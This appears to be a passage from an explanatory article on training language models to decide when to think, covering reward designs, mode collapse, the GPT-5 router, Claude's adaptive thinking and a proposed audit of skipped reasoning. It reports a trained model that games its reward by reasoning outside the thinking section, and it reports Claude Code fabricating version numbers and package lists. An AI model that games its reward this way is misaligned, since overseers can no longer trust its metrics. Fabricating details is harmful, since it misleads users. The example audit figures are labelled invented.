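| Question | Right: short / thinking | AdaptThink: skip / think | Thinkless: skip / think | AutoThink: skip / think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% / 97% | **0.03** / 0 | **0.90** / 0.84 | **1.85** / 0.97 |
| Medium | 70% / 95% | −0.20 / **0** | 0.40 / **0.81** | **1.10** / 0.95 |
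| Hard | 30% / 95% | −0.60 / **0** | −0.40 / **0.81** | −0.10 / **0.95** |
| Too hard in either mode | 10% / 12% | **0.03** / 0 | −0.80 / **−0.77** | −0.70 / **0.12** |

All three rewards lead to the same choice on the easy and hard questions. On the medium question, AutoThink's basic reward favours skipping the thinking, even though this lowers accuracy by 25 points. The reward works much like a confidence gate, because skipping has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a correct answer without thinking is above (1 + t)/3, where t is the chance after thinking. That cutoff is never higher than 67%.

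Only AdaptThink's reward favours skipping thinking when a question is too hard for the model in either mode. Thinkless penalises thinking only when the answer is right, so thinking about a problem the model cannot solve carries almost no penalty. Results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are consistent with this difference. Starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, Thinkless thought about every problem, while AdaptThink skipped thinking in 40% of its replies. The methods also differ in other ways, so the reward may not fully explain the gap.

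### Collapse into one mode

Training often produces a model that always thinks or never does, a failure called mode collapse. Training methods differ largely in how they prevent it.

At the start of training, a reasoning model thinks before answering every question, so ordinary training gives it no short replies to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the first token themselves, so that about half the replies to each question skip thinking. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's replies to competition problems fell below 2,000 tokens when trained this way, whereas with ordinary GRPO they shrank only to about 3,500 tokens and then grew again.

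AutoThink uses a prompt to get replies both with and without thinking. Tu and colleagues found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 sometimes skip thinking if the thinking section already begins with an ellipsis. When they then trained with the basic reward, the model soon thought before every answer. Its average accuracy probably explains this. Before this training, across five maths tests, the model was right 37.5% of the time when told not to think and 48.6% when thinking. At those rates, the average reward is 3 × 0.375 − 1 = 0.13 for skipping and 0.49 for thinking. Until the model can tell which questions need thinking, it gets the most reward by always thinking, and once it does that, it produces no short replies from which to learn the difference.

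Adding a reward for brevity caused the opposite collapse, in which the model stopped thinking altogether. Skipping thinking is the easiest way to write less, so such a reward can teach a model to skip it before the model has learned when that is safe.

Tu and colleagues therefore train in three stages:

1. They reduce the rewards of whichever mode is more common in the batch. If 80% of replies use thinking, a right answer after thinking earns 0.4 instead of 1, and a wrong one earns −0.6 instead of 0.
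2. They remove this correction, allow longer replies and use the basic reward, which improves accuracy in both modes.
3. They add a small reward for brevity among right answers, and for length among wrong ones.

The full sequence reached 51.7% on the five tests. Leaving out the middle stage gave 47.6% with replies of similar length.

Thinkless addresses a different cause. Its model begins each reply with a token that selects either thinking or a short answer, and standard GRPO divides the training signal by the length of the reply. That token therefore counts a tenth as much in a 5,000-token reply as in a 500-token one, and training adjusts the choice to think much more slowly than the choice to skip thinking. When Fang and colleagues trained with standard GRPO, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 replies in a step used thinking after 120 steps. They fixed this by giving the mode token a constant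 weight of 1/1,000. With a weight of 0.5, the model settled on a mode earlier in training, but it assigned questions to thinking before the short mode had time to improve on them.

Preference training can fail in a similar way. In *Ada-RS* (2026), Qwen3-8B still thought before every tool call after simple direct preference optimisation. Filtering the training samples with a reward that also counted efficiency made the model think much less often while keeping its accuracy.

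### Results on maths

The three methods can be compared fairly closely, because their developers all trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same collection of about 40,000 maths problems. These are the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Method | Accuracy: before → after | Tokens: before → after | Thinks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink | 80.6% → 82.0% | 4,887 → 1,782 | 23% |
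| Thinkless | 86.1% → 81.8% | 5,675 → 2,555 | 52% |
| AutoThink | 83.1% → 84.0% | 5,622 → 2,195 | about 18% |

The starting figures differ because the groups used different test settings, including different length limits. The figure for how often AutoThink thinks is calculated from its accuracy in each mode. All three methods cut token use by more than half. Thinkless lost 4 points of accuracy, some of them during the warm-up, when the model learned to write in both modes.

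Training on 40,000 maths problems also improves the models' answers, so the gains in accuracy don't show that the models choose well when to think. With no bonus for skipping thinking, AdaptThink's average accuracy on three maths tests rose by 5.5 points and its responses became 33% shorter. With a bonus of 0.05, accuracy rose by 2.4 points and responses became 53% shorter. With a bonus of 0.1, accuracy fell by 0.5 points and responses became 65% shorter.

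### A curve of score against thinking

A single result doesn't show what a user gives up by having the model think less. At ByteDance, Lou, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *AdaCoT*, trained four versions of a large in-house model to trace the trade-off. Another model first labelled each training question as needing thought or not, following written principles such as whether it takes several steps of reasoning. The reward then had a penalty for skipping thought on questions labelled as needing it, and another for thinking on the rest. Changing the sizes of the two penalties produced these average scores on 15 benchmarks:

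| Penalty for skipping / for thinking | Thinks on | Score | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never thinks | 0% | 47.7% | |
| 0.1 / 0.3 | 43.1% | 59.7% | 55.2% |
| 0.2 / 0.3 | 53.3% | 62.8% | 56.9% |
| 0.3 / 0.3 | 65.4% | 64.3% | 59.0% |
| 0.3 / 0.1 | 67.7% | 64.4% | 59.4% |
| Always thinks | 100% | 65.0% | |

The last column shows the score from thinking on the same share of questions as AdaCoT, but choosing them at random. It is calculated from the scores of the model that never thinks and the model that always thinks. AdaCoT scores 4.5 to 5.9 points higher.

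Whether AdaCoT is better than always thinking depends on how large a penalty we put on thinking. The version that thought on 53.3% of questions scored 62.8%, and it scored 65.3% when a prompt told it to think every time. If we subtract 0.05 of a right answer each time the model thinks, always thinking scores 0.653 − 0.05 = 0.603 per question, and choosing scores 0.628 − 0.533 × 0.05 = 0.601. The two are nearly tied at that penalty, and choosing is better if the penalty is larger.

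Lou and colleagues also found that training on maths can teach a model to think about every prompt, because nearly all the problems in the training set benefit from thought. They tested this on 1,000 everyday prompts, about half of which were labelled as needing thought. After maths training, the model thought about practically every prompt, so its choices matched the labels only 50.6% of the time. Agreement was 81.3% when they left the token that selects the mode out of the training signal during maths training.

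Training on short answers can remove thinking just as easily. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on maths answers with empty thinking sections soon stopped models from reasoning about both maths and chemistry. Excluding the empty sections from the training signal mostly prevented this. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) shows that a model in this state may still be able to reason. After further training on instructions, 9-billion-parameter models no longer started reasoning on their own, and their accuracy fell to between 22% and 34%. When the researchers opened the thinking section for them, most were about as accurate as before this training.

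### Methods from 2026

Several newer methods train the choice of mode separately from the answers. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) uses entropy to train the token that sets the mode and ordinary rewards to train the rest of the reply. *Switch-Reasoner* (2026) treats thinking as a tool that a vision-language model can call.

The approach that needs the least memory and compute comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*. They train only the first token of each reply and use the rest only to check whether the answer is right. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they calculate that this lowers peak memory from 436 to 155 gibibytes, or to 51 with a LoRA adapter. They estimate that training takes about 2% of the total compute earlier methods use.

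The reward Kim and colleagues use doesn't quite measure the gain from thinking. For each question, they take the number of right answers in each mode, subtract that mode's average over the whole batch, and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose the short mode averages 40% with a standard deviation of 30 points, and thinking averages 85% with a standard deviation of 20. If the short mode gets 70% on a question and thinking gets 100%, the short mode is 1.0 standard deviations above its average and thinking is only 0.75 above. If the model starts out equally likely to choose either mode, training favours the short mode on this question, although thinking would add 30 points. Kim and colleagues also multiply the short mode's rewards by a factor slightly above 1 to encourage the model to choose it, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels this factor.

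Training may not be necessary. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of switching modes on six models with 2 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, using maths, science and programming problems. A prompt that let an untrained model choose its own mode was more accurate than always thinking on four of the six. For the largest, Kimi-K2.5, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 80.8% with 17% fewer tokens. On gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, accuracy fell by 3.5 and 5.2 points respectively. The best strategy changed with the size of the model and the type of task, so a method that works on one small maths model may not be the best one for other models or tasks.

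Other systems adjust how much they reason during the reply. *MixReasoning* (2025) switches between concise and detailed reasoning according to the model's confidence in its recent tokens. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a 4-billion-parameter controller that reads another model's reasoning as it is generated. At paragraph breaks, the controller can let the reasoning continue or prompt the model to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or conclude. Reinforcement learning trains only the controller, with a bonus for shorter reasoning only when the answer is right.

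With the 7-billion-parameter model used in training, MetaCtrl raised average accuracy on four maths and science tests from 53.3% to 59.0% and cut token use by 47%. Some of that improvement may depend on the test settings, because without the controller the model scored 85.2% on MATH-500 in these tests but 90.2% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Too large a bonus for brevity again reduced accuracy. Doubling it lowered the AIME score from 56.7% to 30.7%, below the 50.0% the model reached without the controller.

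MetaCtrl also worked on models it had not been trained with. On Qwen3-14B, it raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.1% and cut token use by 54%. The controller had no record of that model's successes and failures, so it must have relied on evidence in the reasoning itself.

### Reasoning that moves into the answer

A model can also satisfy the reward by leaving its thinking section empty and reasoning in the answer. Tu and colleagues tested for this by forcing their trained 1.5-billion-parameter model to skip thinking on the five maths tests:

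| | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, thinking | 48.6% | 10,633 |
| Before training, told not to think | 37.5% | 2,528 |
| After training, free to choose | 51.7% | 5,108 |
| After training, forced to skip | 50.9% | 4,722 |

Before training, skipping the thinking section lowered accuracy by 11 points. After training, it lowered accuracy by less than 1 point and token use by only 8%, so the model was evidently doing most of its reasoning outside that section. Tu and colleagues list this as a form of reward hacking. AutoThink does reduce token use, but its rate of skipping is a poor measure of how often the model answers without reasoning.

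AdaptThink had less of this problem. Zhang and colleagues found words such as "Wait" in 4.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's short replies, up from 0.9% before training. They suggest giving such replies no reward.

Training can make a model's replies more like those of thinking mode even without a reward for skipping thinking. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes this happening when training rewards only correct answers. In Qwen3-8B, a single training step moved the activations toward thinking mode, whether the step reinforced right answers or penalised wrong ones.

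### The model's own errors, or the look of the question?

A model could learn to choose well on maths tests in two ways. It could use some sign of its own chance of error, or it could learn that long number theory problems need thought and short shopping problems don't. Either would produce more thinking on harder problems, which is the result these papers usually report. In *When2Think* (2026), for example, the share of replies with thinking rises from about 20% on the easiest level of MATH-500 to over 70% on the hardest, but people assigned those levels, so they don't directly measure the model's own chance of error.

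Tu and colleagues sorted the problems by how often the original model solved them in 16 attempts, which is a better measure of difficulty. With the ellipsis prompt alone, the model skipped thinking at about the same rate at every level of difficulty. After training, it skipped thinking less often on harder problems than on easier ones. The measure still has a drawback, because problems that are hard for the model also tend to look hard.

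Giving the same questions to different models helps to separate the two explanations. If the choice depended only on how hard a question looks to people, models of different ability would choose alike. The table compares AdaptThink's two models, with the gain from thinking measured before training:

| Test | 1.5B: gain | 1.5B: skips | 7B: gain | 7B: skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 9.2 points | 86.9% | 2.8 points | 99.6% |
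| MATH-500 | 13.4 points | 76.8% | 9.6 points | 76.6% |
| AIME | 15.4 points | 40.4% | 29.3 points | 6.3% |
| MMLU (not in training) | 15.1 points | 16.4% | 12.2 points | 16.4% |

The larger model gains less from thinking on the word problems and skips it more often there, while on AIME it gains more and skips it less often. This suggests that training fits the choice to each model's own results, and not just to how hard the problems are in general. But training may fit the choice only to types of problem rather than to each problem, since a model that had learned how much thinking helps it on problems that look like AIME would produce the same figures.

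The only test of transfer to new subjects that Zhang and colleagues report is MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Both models skipped thinking on 16.4% of the questions, far less than on MATH-500, although the average gain from thinking was fairly similar. The models may have kept thinking by default on questions unlike those in training. The averages don't show whether this happened, because thinking about most questions is right if the gain is spread evenly and wasteful if it comes from a few. Accuracy on MMLU didn't fall, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how the trained models would have done if they had always thought. Kim and colleagues report that learning when to think on maths problems carries over to science and programming, but note that earlier work leaves open whether thinking still tracks difficulty outside maths.

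AdaCoT's scores on individual benchmarks allow a rough estimate of how much the type of question matters. The version that thinks on 53.3% of queries does so on every AIME problem, 53% of another set of maths problems and none of the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA. A model that thought at the same rate on each benchmark, but picked the questions within it at random, would score about 60.6% on average, compared with 56.9% for random choice across all benchmarks and 62.8% for AdaCoT itself. About three fifths of AdaCoT's advantage over random choice could therefore come from recognising the kind of question from its topic and format.

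The remaining 2.2 points probably overestimate how well AdaCoT picks questions within a benchmark, because they include differences between separately trained models. On the two AIME sets, AdaCoT beat the always-thinking model by 1.3 and 5.7 points, although both models thought about every problem.

AdaCoT was also the least likely of these methods to teach a model about its own errors, because its labels describe how another model judged the question. Lou and colleagues showed how easily wording can sway such a judgement. A version that first wrote a short assessment rated "What is the tallest mountain in the world?" as simple and answered it without thinking first. When the prompt began "After careful consideration, answer", the model rated the same question as relatively difficult and thought about it, although the question was no harder. Lou and colleagues present this as a way for users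 to control thinking, and it is useful for that.

Topic also affects whether a model thinks when the format stays the same. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) told four models to answer MMLU questions without thinking. They followed the instruction least often on science and maths, where they were also most accurate. The topic may trigger reasoning whether or not a model needs it, but the models may also have been accurate on those questions because they kept reasoning. The study tested whether models follow an instruction not to think, rather than whether they choose well after being trained to decide for themselves.

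A stronger test would use questions that look alike and differ only in how much thinking helps. The main experiments on AdaptThink, Thinkless, AutoThink and AdaCoT include no such test. *When2Think* comes closest with GSM-Plus, a set of altered arithmetic word problems. Its method used more tokens on these problems and raised the share solved in at least one of three attempts by 6.3 points. The result is encouraging for questions that look easier than they are, but it concerns how much the model wrote rather than whether it chose to think. AdaptThink's reward would favour thinking on the car wash question if the model needed to think to answer it. But its 40,000 training problems were all maths, so the model had no obvious opportunity to learn that such a question could be harder than it looks.

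Another test is to improve the model and check whether it then skips thinking more often. Thinkless offers partial evidence, since its model thought more often early in training and began to skip more as its short answers improved. But the reward was still training the choice throughout, so the model could have learned to skip more without detecting its own improvement. A cleaner experiment would stop training the choice, teach the model to solve one kind of problem in short mode, and check whether it then skipped thinking on those problems. A model that based its choice on how the problems looked would keep thinking about them. None of the four methods' main experiments includes this test either.

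## Checking the choice in products that people use

Companies have built the choice of when to think into their products in two ways. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a router, a separate program that sends each message to either a fast model or a thinking model. Anthropic lets its model, Claude, decide whether to think, and OpenAI has also used this design. Both designs are harder to check in use than on a benchmark, because users' questions don't come with an answer key.

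### The GPT-5 router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company kept training the router on users' switches between models, their preferences among responses, and measured correctness. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the general idea of routing had been around since about 2018.

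Of these signals, only measured correctness is direct evidence of how much thinking improves an answer. Users may switch models because an answer was wrong, because it was slow, or because they disliked its tone. A user who believes a confident wrong answer from the fast model has no reason to switch.

A router judges questions that another model will answer, but this may be only a small handicap, since the models that Moran and Whiting tested predicted one another's success about as well as their own. The choice of model did affect accuracy on SimpleQA without web access, where GPT-5's thinking model answered 55% of questions correctly and its fast model answered 46%.

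The router greatly increased the use of thinking. Soon after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. These figures suggest that few people turn thinking on when they have to do it themselves, but they don't show whether the router used thinking for the right questions.

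OpenAI has since returned most of the choice to users. Later in August 2025 it added manual settings called Auto, Fast and Thinking, though Altman expected most users to want Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record the later changes:

| Date | Change to automatic switching |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI removes it for users on the Free and Go plans |
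| March 2026 | It becomes an optional setting on paid plans |
| June 2026 | Plus and Pro users choose between Instant, Medium and higher levels, and decide whether Instant may switch to Medium |
| September 2026 | OpenAI retires it for Plus and Pro, except for safety purposes |

At the end of October 2026, paying users set the amount of thinking with a slider, and Free and Go users had a Think button. Automatic thinking remained as a setting in ChatGPT Business, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

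ChatGPT's "Fast answers" feature, from April 2026, resembles a confidence gate. ChatGPT responds more quickly to common factual questions when it has a high-confidence answer ready and the question doesn't call for a personalised reply. OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement how it measures confidence. As with any such gate, confident errors would get through, but they are probably rarest on common factual questions.

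### Models that decide for themselves

GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, was OpenAI's first fast chat model that could decide to think before answering harder questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), this significantly improved its results in maths and programming. A companion model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, adjusted how long it thought, and was about twice as fast as its predecessor on the fastest ChatGPT tasks and about twice as slow on the slowest.

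The router still chose between the two models. Willison, in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, found the new arrangement more confusing than the original router. A question that needed thought could now be mishandled at two points, because the router might send it to Instant and Instant might then answer without thinking. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026.

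Claude's version, called adaptive thinking, is still in use. Claude judges the complexity of each request and decides whether to think and for how long. Developers influence the decision with a setting called effort, whose levels Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes as follows:

| Effort | When Claude thinks |
|---|---|
| Max | Always, with no limit on depth |
| Xhigh | Always, and deeply |
| High (default) | Almost always |
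| Medium | Moderately, and may skip simple queries |
| Low | As little as possible, and skips simple tasks where speed matters most |

Effort therefore changes both how often and how deeply Claude thinks. Developers can also adjust how often it thinks with instructions, such as asking it to think hard or to answer directly, but Anthropic warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording. Anthropic recommends keeping one effort level throughout a conversation, because after a change Claude has to process earlier text again at full price. This makes it expensive to correct Claude's choices by changing the effort between messages.

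Judging a request by its complexity works only if complex requests are the ones that benefit from thought. The car wash question is an obvious exception, and a case involving Claude's coding tool suggests that requests for exact details may be another.

### Claude Code in April 2026

Claude Code is an agent that reads and edits code and runs commands for programmers. In early 2026, many users complained that its work had gotten worse. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Fortune, 2026).

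One user published an analysis arguing that the depth of Claude's thinking had fallen by about two thirds by late February. An engineer on the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, replied that two changes might be relevant. Adaptive thinking had become the default on February 9, with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, and in early March the default effort had dropped from high to medium. Some users objected that Claude Code rushed its work even at high effort. The engineer asked for examples, and one user gave the IDs of five sessions.

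After reading all five transcripts, bcherny confirmed that every request had used high effort. Claude had made up a version number for the programming interface of the payments company Stripe, part of an identifier for a saved version of the code, and a list of software packages. The turns (single responses within a longer session) with these fabrications "had zero reasoning emitted", while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The engineer suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off so that Claude would have a fixed thinking budget.

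The same user switched off adaptive thinking and soon reported similarly poor results. In one new session, Claude repeatedly corrected itself before it found the answer. In another, it made up an answer without doing any research. The user concluded that this wasn't the solution. Another user said that switching off adaptive thinking made a huge difference, but supplied no transcripts.

On April 23, Anthropic published its findings in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which named three causes:

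| Cause | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort as the default | March 4 to April 7 | Less thinking, and complaints that Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| A bug in clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Claude kept losing its earlier reasoning and became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

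Adaptive thinking is not among the three causes, and Anthropic doesn't mention what came of the engineer's suspicion. The three causes also don't clearly account for the five transcripts. Those sessions used high effort, so the lower default didn't affect them. The engineer still described medium as the default, so the exchange must have come before the instruction to write less. The bug removed old reasoning, so it could have contributed if the user had returned to sessions after more than an hour, because Claude might then have lost details it had already worked out. But Anthropic doesn't describe the bug as stopping Claude from producing new reasoning.

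The bug could also help explain why switching off adaptive thinking didn't work. If the bug affected the new sessions, they would have gone badly whether or not Claude thought on every turn.

### What five transcripts can show

The transcripts are decent evidence that Claude sometimes skipped thinking at high effort and then made something up. They can't show how often this happened, because the user chose sessions that had gone wrong. They also don't show whether thinking would have prevented the errors.

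The most important missing number is how many turns without reasoning were correct. Suppose reasoning made no difference to accuracy. If Claude had skipped it on 80% of turns, there would be about a 51% chance that all three fabrications fell on those turns (0.8³ = 0.51). At 20%, the chance would be under 1% (0.2³ = 0.008). The engineer's comment doesn't give the actual share of turns without reasoning.

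Even a strong association between skipping thinking and making errors may not mean that one causes the other. A request for a version number looks like simple recall, so Claude may be inclined to answer it immediately. But a version number is also the kind of detail that a model often doesn't know, so Claude might get it wrong even if it thought first.

If Claude had never seen a detail, thinking would have helped only by leading Claude to look it up, which it could have done with a single command. The user's later attempts didn't test this because they were new tasks, rather than the same turns repeated with thinking on.

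### An audit of the turns that skipped thinking

Repeating the same turns with thinking on would give a company much better evidence. Suppose it collects 10,000 turns from ordinary use, and the model skipped thinking on 4,000 of them. The company draws 400 of those at random, restores each conversation to the point just before the response, and runs the model again with thinking forced on. Graders mark both answers without knowing which is which. Here are some invented results:

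| First answer → answer after thinking | Sampled turns | Estimate for all 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 352 | 3,520 |
| Wrong → right | 18 | 180 |
| Right → wrong | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong → wrong | 24 | 240 |

Thinking corrected 18 of the 400 answers, or 4.5%, so the model missed an estimated 180 turns that needed thought. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.9% to 7.0%, or 115 to 280 turns.

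Thinking also spoiled six answers, so accuracy rose by 3 points, from 89.5% to 92.5%. If each use of thinking counts as a loss of 0.05 of a right answer, as in the earlier examples, thinking on all 4,000 turns would lose the equivalent of 80 right answers overall. Thinking on only the 180 missed turns would gain the equivalent of 171. The company would therefore benefit if the model chose better when to think, but not if it simply thought on every turn.

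Some of the 18 corrections may be due to chance, since a model can give a different answer when it runs again even without thinking. To measure this, the company can rerun the same 400 turns with thinking off. If seven wrong answers become right, only about 11 of the 18 corrections are due to thinking, and the estimate falls from 180 turns to about 110. The net gain of 3 points is less affected, because random variation makes right answers wrong about as often as it makes wrong answers right.

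Grading errors could be a bigger problem. To check facts in ChatGPT's responses, OpenAI used a model with web access as the grader, and people agreed with its judgements of individual claims 75% of the time. Where they disagreed, the grader tended to be right on closer inspection. But even a 5% error rate would create about 17 false corrections among the 352 pairs in which both answers were right, nearly as many corrections as the audit found. People should therefore check all 24 pairs in which the grade changed, and a sample of the others in case the grader missed a change.

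The company also has to be sure that the model really skipped thinking. In Claude Code, a change in February 2026 hid thinking from the screen and from transcripts stored on users' computers. bcherny warned that this had probably distorted the published analysis, because thinking that had taken place could be missing from the transcript. The company's record of reasoning tokens is more reliable.

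Forcing the model to think can change more than whether it thinks. With a router, it means switching to another model, so the audit measures the combined effect of the switch and the thinking. With Claude, raising the effort to xhigh makes it think every time, but also more deeply than it might have by choice. Auditing a coding agent requires a copy of the files as they were when it chose whether to think, since later edits could change the right answer.

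A random sample will contain few examples of rare kinds of request. If questions about version numbers made up 1% of the skipped turns, a sample of 400 would contain about four. The company could sample such questions more heavily and adjust for this when it calculates the overall rate.

### Thinking that changed nothing

The audit so far counts only missed opportunities to think, so a model that always thought would do perfectly. The company should also take 400 of the 6,000 turns on which the model did think and rerun them with thinking off. Again, the numbers are invented:

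| Answer with thinking → without | Sampled turns | Estimate for all 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 300 | 4,500 |
| Right → wrong | 60 | 900 |
| Wrong → right | 8 | 120 |
| Wrong → wrong | 32 | 480 |

Thinking raised accuracy by 13 points overall. But it didn't change whether the answer was right on 332 of the 400 turns (83%), and it made a right answer wrong on 2%. Thinking may still have been useful on some of the 332 turns where correctness didn't change, for example by giving the model better grounds for its confidence.

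The two samples also give the score suggested earlier for how well a model chooses when to think. Thinking would help on an estimated 180 + 900 = 1,080 turns, and the model thought on 900 of them, or 83%. It wouldn't help on the other 8,920, and the model thought on 5,100 of those, or 57%. The score is the difference, 0.26. A model that always thought or chose at random would score 0.

Anthropic recommends a simpler test to developers who use instructions to change how often Claude thinks. The test is to run a representative sample of requests with and without the instruction, then compare how often Claude thinks, how many tokens it uses, how long it takes and how good its answers are. This shows whether the instruction improves results on average, but developers have to compare the two answers to each request to find the requests where Claude misjudged whether to think.

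Real use also matters because a company's own tests can miss a problem. In Anthropic's tests, the model at medium effort was only slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic also tested the instruction to write less for several weeks and found no problem. It saw the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt one at a time.

### What moves the threshold

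A company may set the threshold for thinking higher than accuracy would justify. Suppose thinking would raise the chance of a right answer from 80% to 90%. This is worthwhile for a user who needs a gain of only 5 percentage points to justify the thinking. The company also has to consider computing costs that a monthly subscription doesn't cover and the chance that an impatient user will leave. If these raise the gain it needs to 15 points, the company does better by having the model answer directly.

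Training on users' preferences can raise the threshold further, because users notice every delay but not every error. If they notice a fraction v of the errors, thinking appears to be worth only v(t − d), and a system that follows their preferences will think when

t − d > c / v

With c = 0.05 and v = 0.3, thinking would have to raise the chance of a right answer by about 17 percentage points instead of 5. v is likely to be especially low for confident errors, so a system trained this way would be least likely to think about questions that look easy but aren't.

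OpenAI's decisions show that demand for speed affects how much its products reason before answering. According to The Decoder, a source told WIRED that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to respond. OpenAI said that Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* emphasised the savings. These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered. In January 2026, OpenAI also reduced thinking time at two settings for paying users, because it had observed that they preferred faster responses.

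Claude Code's users, by contrast, wanted more thinking. Anthropic had lowered the default effort because long thinking made the program seem frozen, but restored high effort after users said they would rather have more intelligence by default and choose less effort for simple tasks. Programmers may be more willing to wait because they are more likely to discover errors, for example when their code fails to run. One user in the Hacker News discussion lost perhaps a day of work before learning that the default had changed.

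Pricing can also encourage unnecessary thinking. Fortune reported that Anthropic moved its business customers to charges based on use. If a customer pays for each token, the company has less reason to limit thinking and may even earn more from thinking that isn't needed. The second half of the audit would matter more to such a customer.

Leaving the choice to users doesn't remove these pressures, because most people keep the default. Even after Anthropic added notices and a visible effort selector to Claude Code, most users stayed on medium. GPT-6 can reduce the delay by starting to answer while it is still thinking and adding to the answer later. The thinking still uses computing power, though, and a user who stops reading early may miss a correction.

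A person who selects Instant also has to guess, before seeing an answer, whether the question needs thought. People, too, are likely to guess wrong on questions that look easy to them. OpenAI could use the same audit to measure how often this happens, by rerunning a sample of Instant questions with thinking on.
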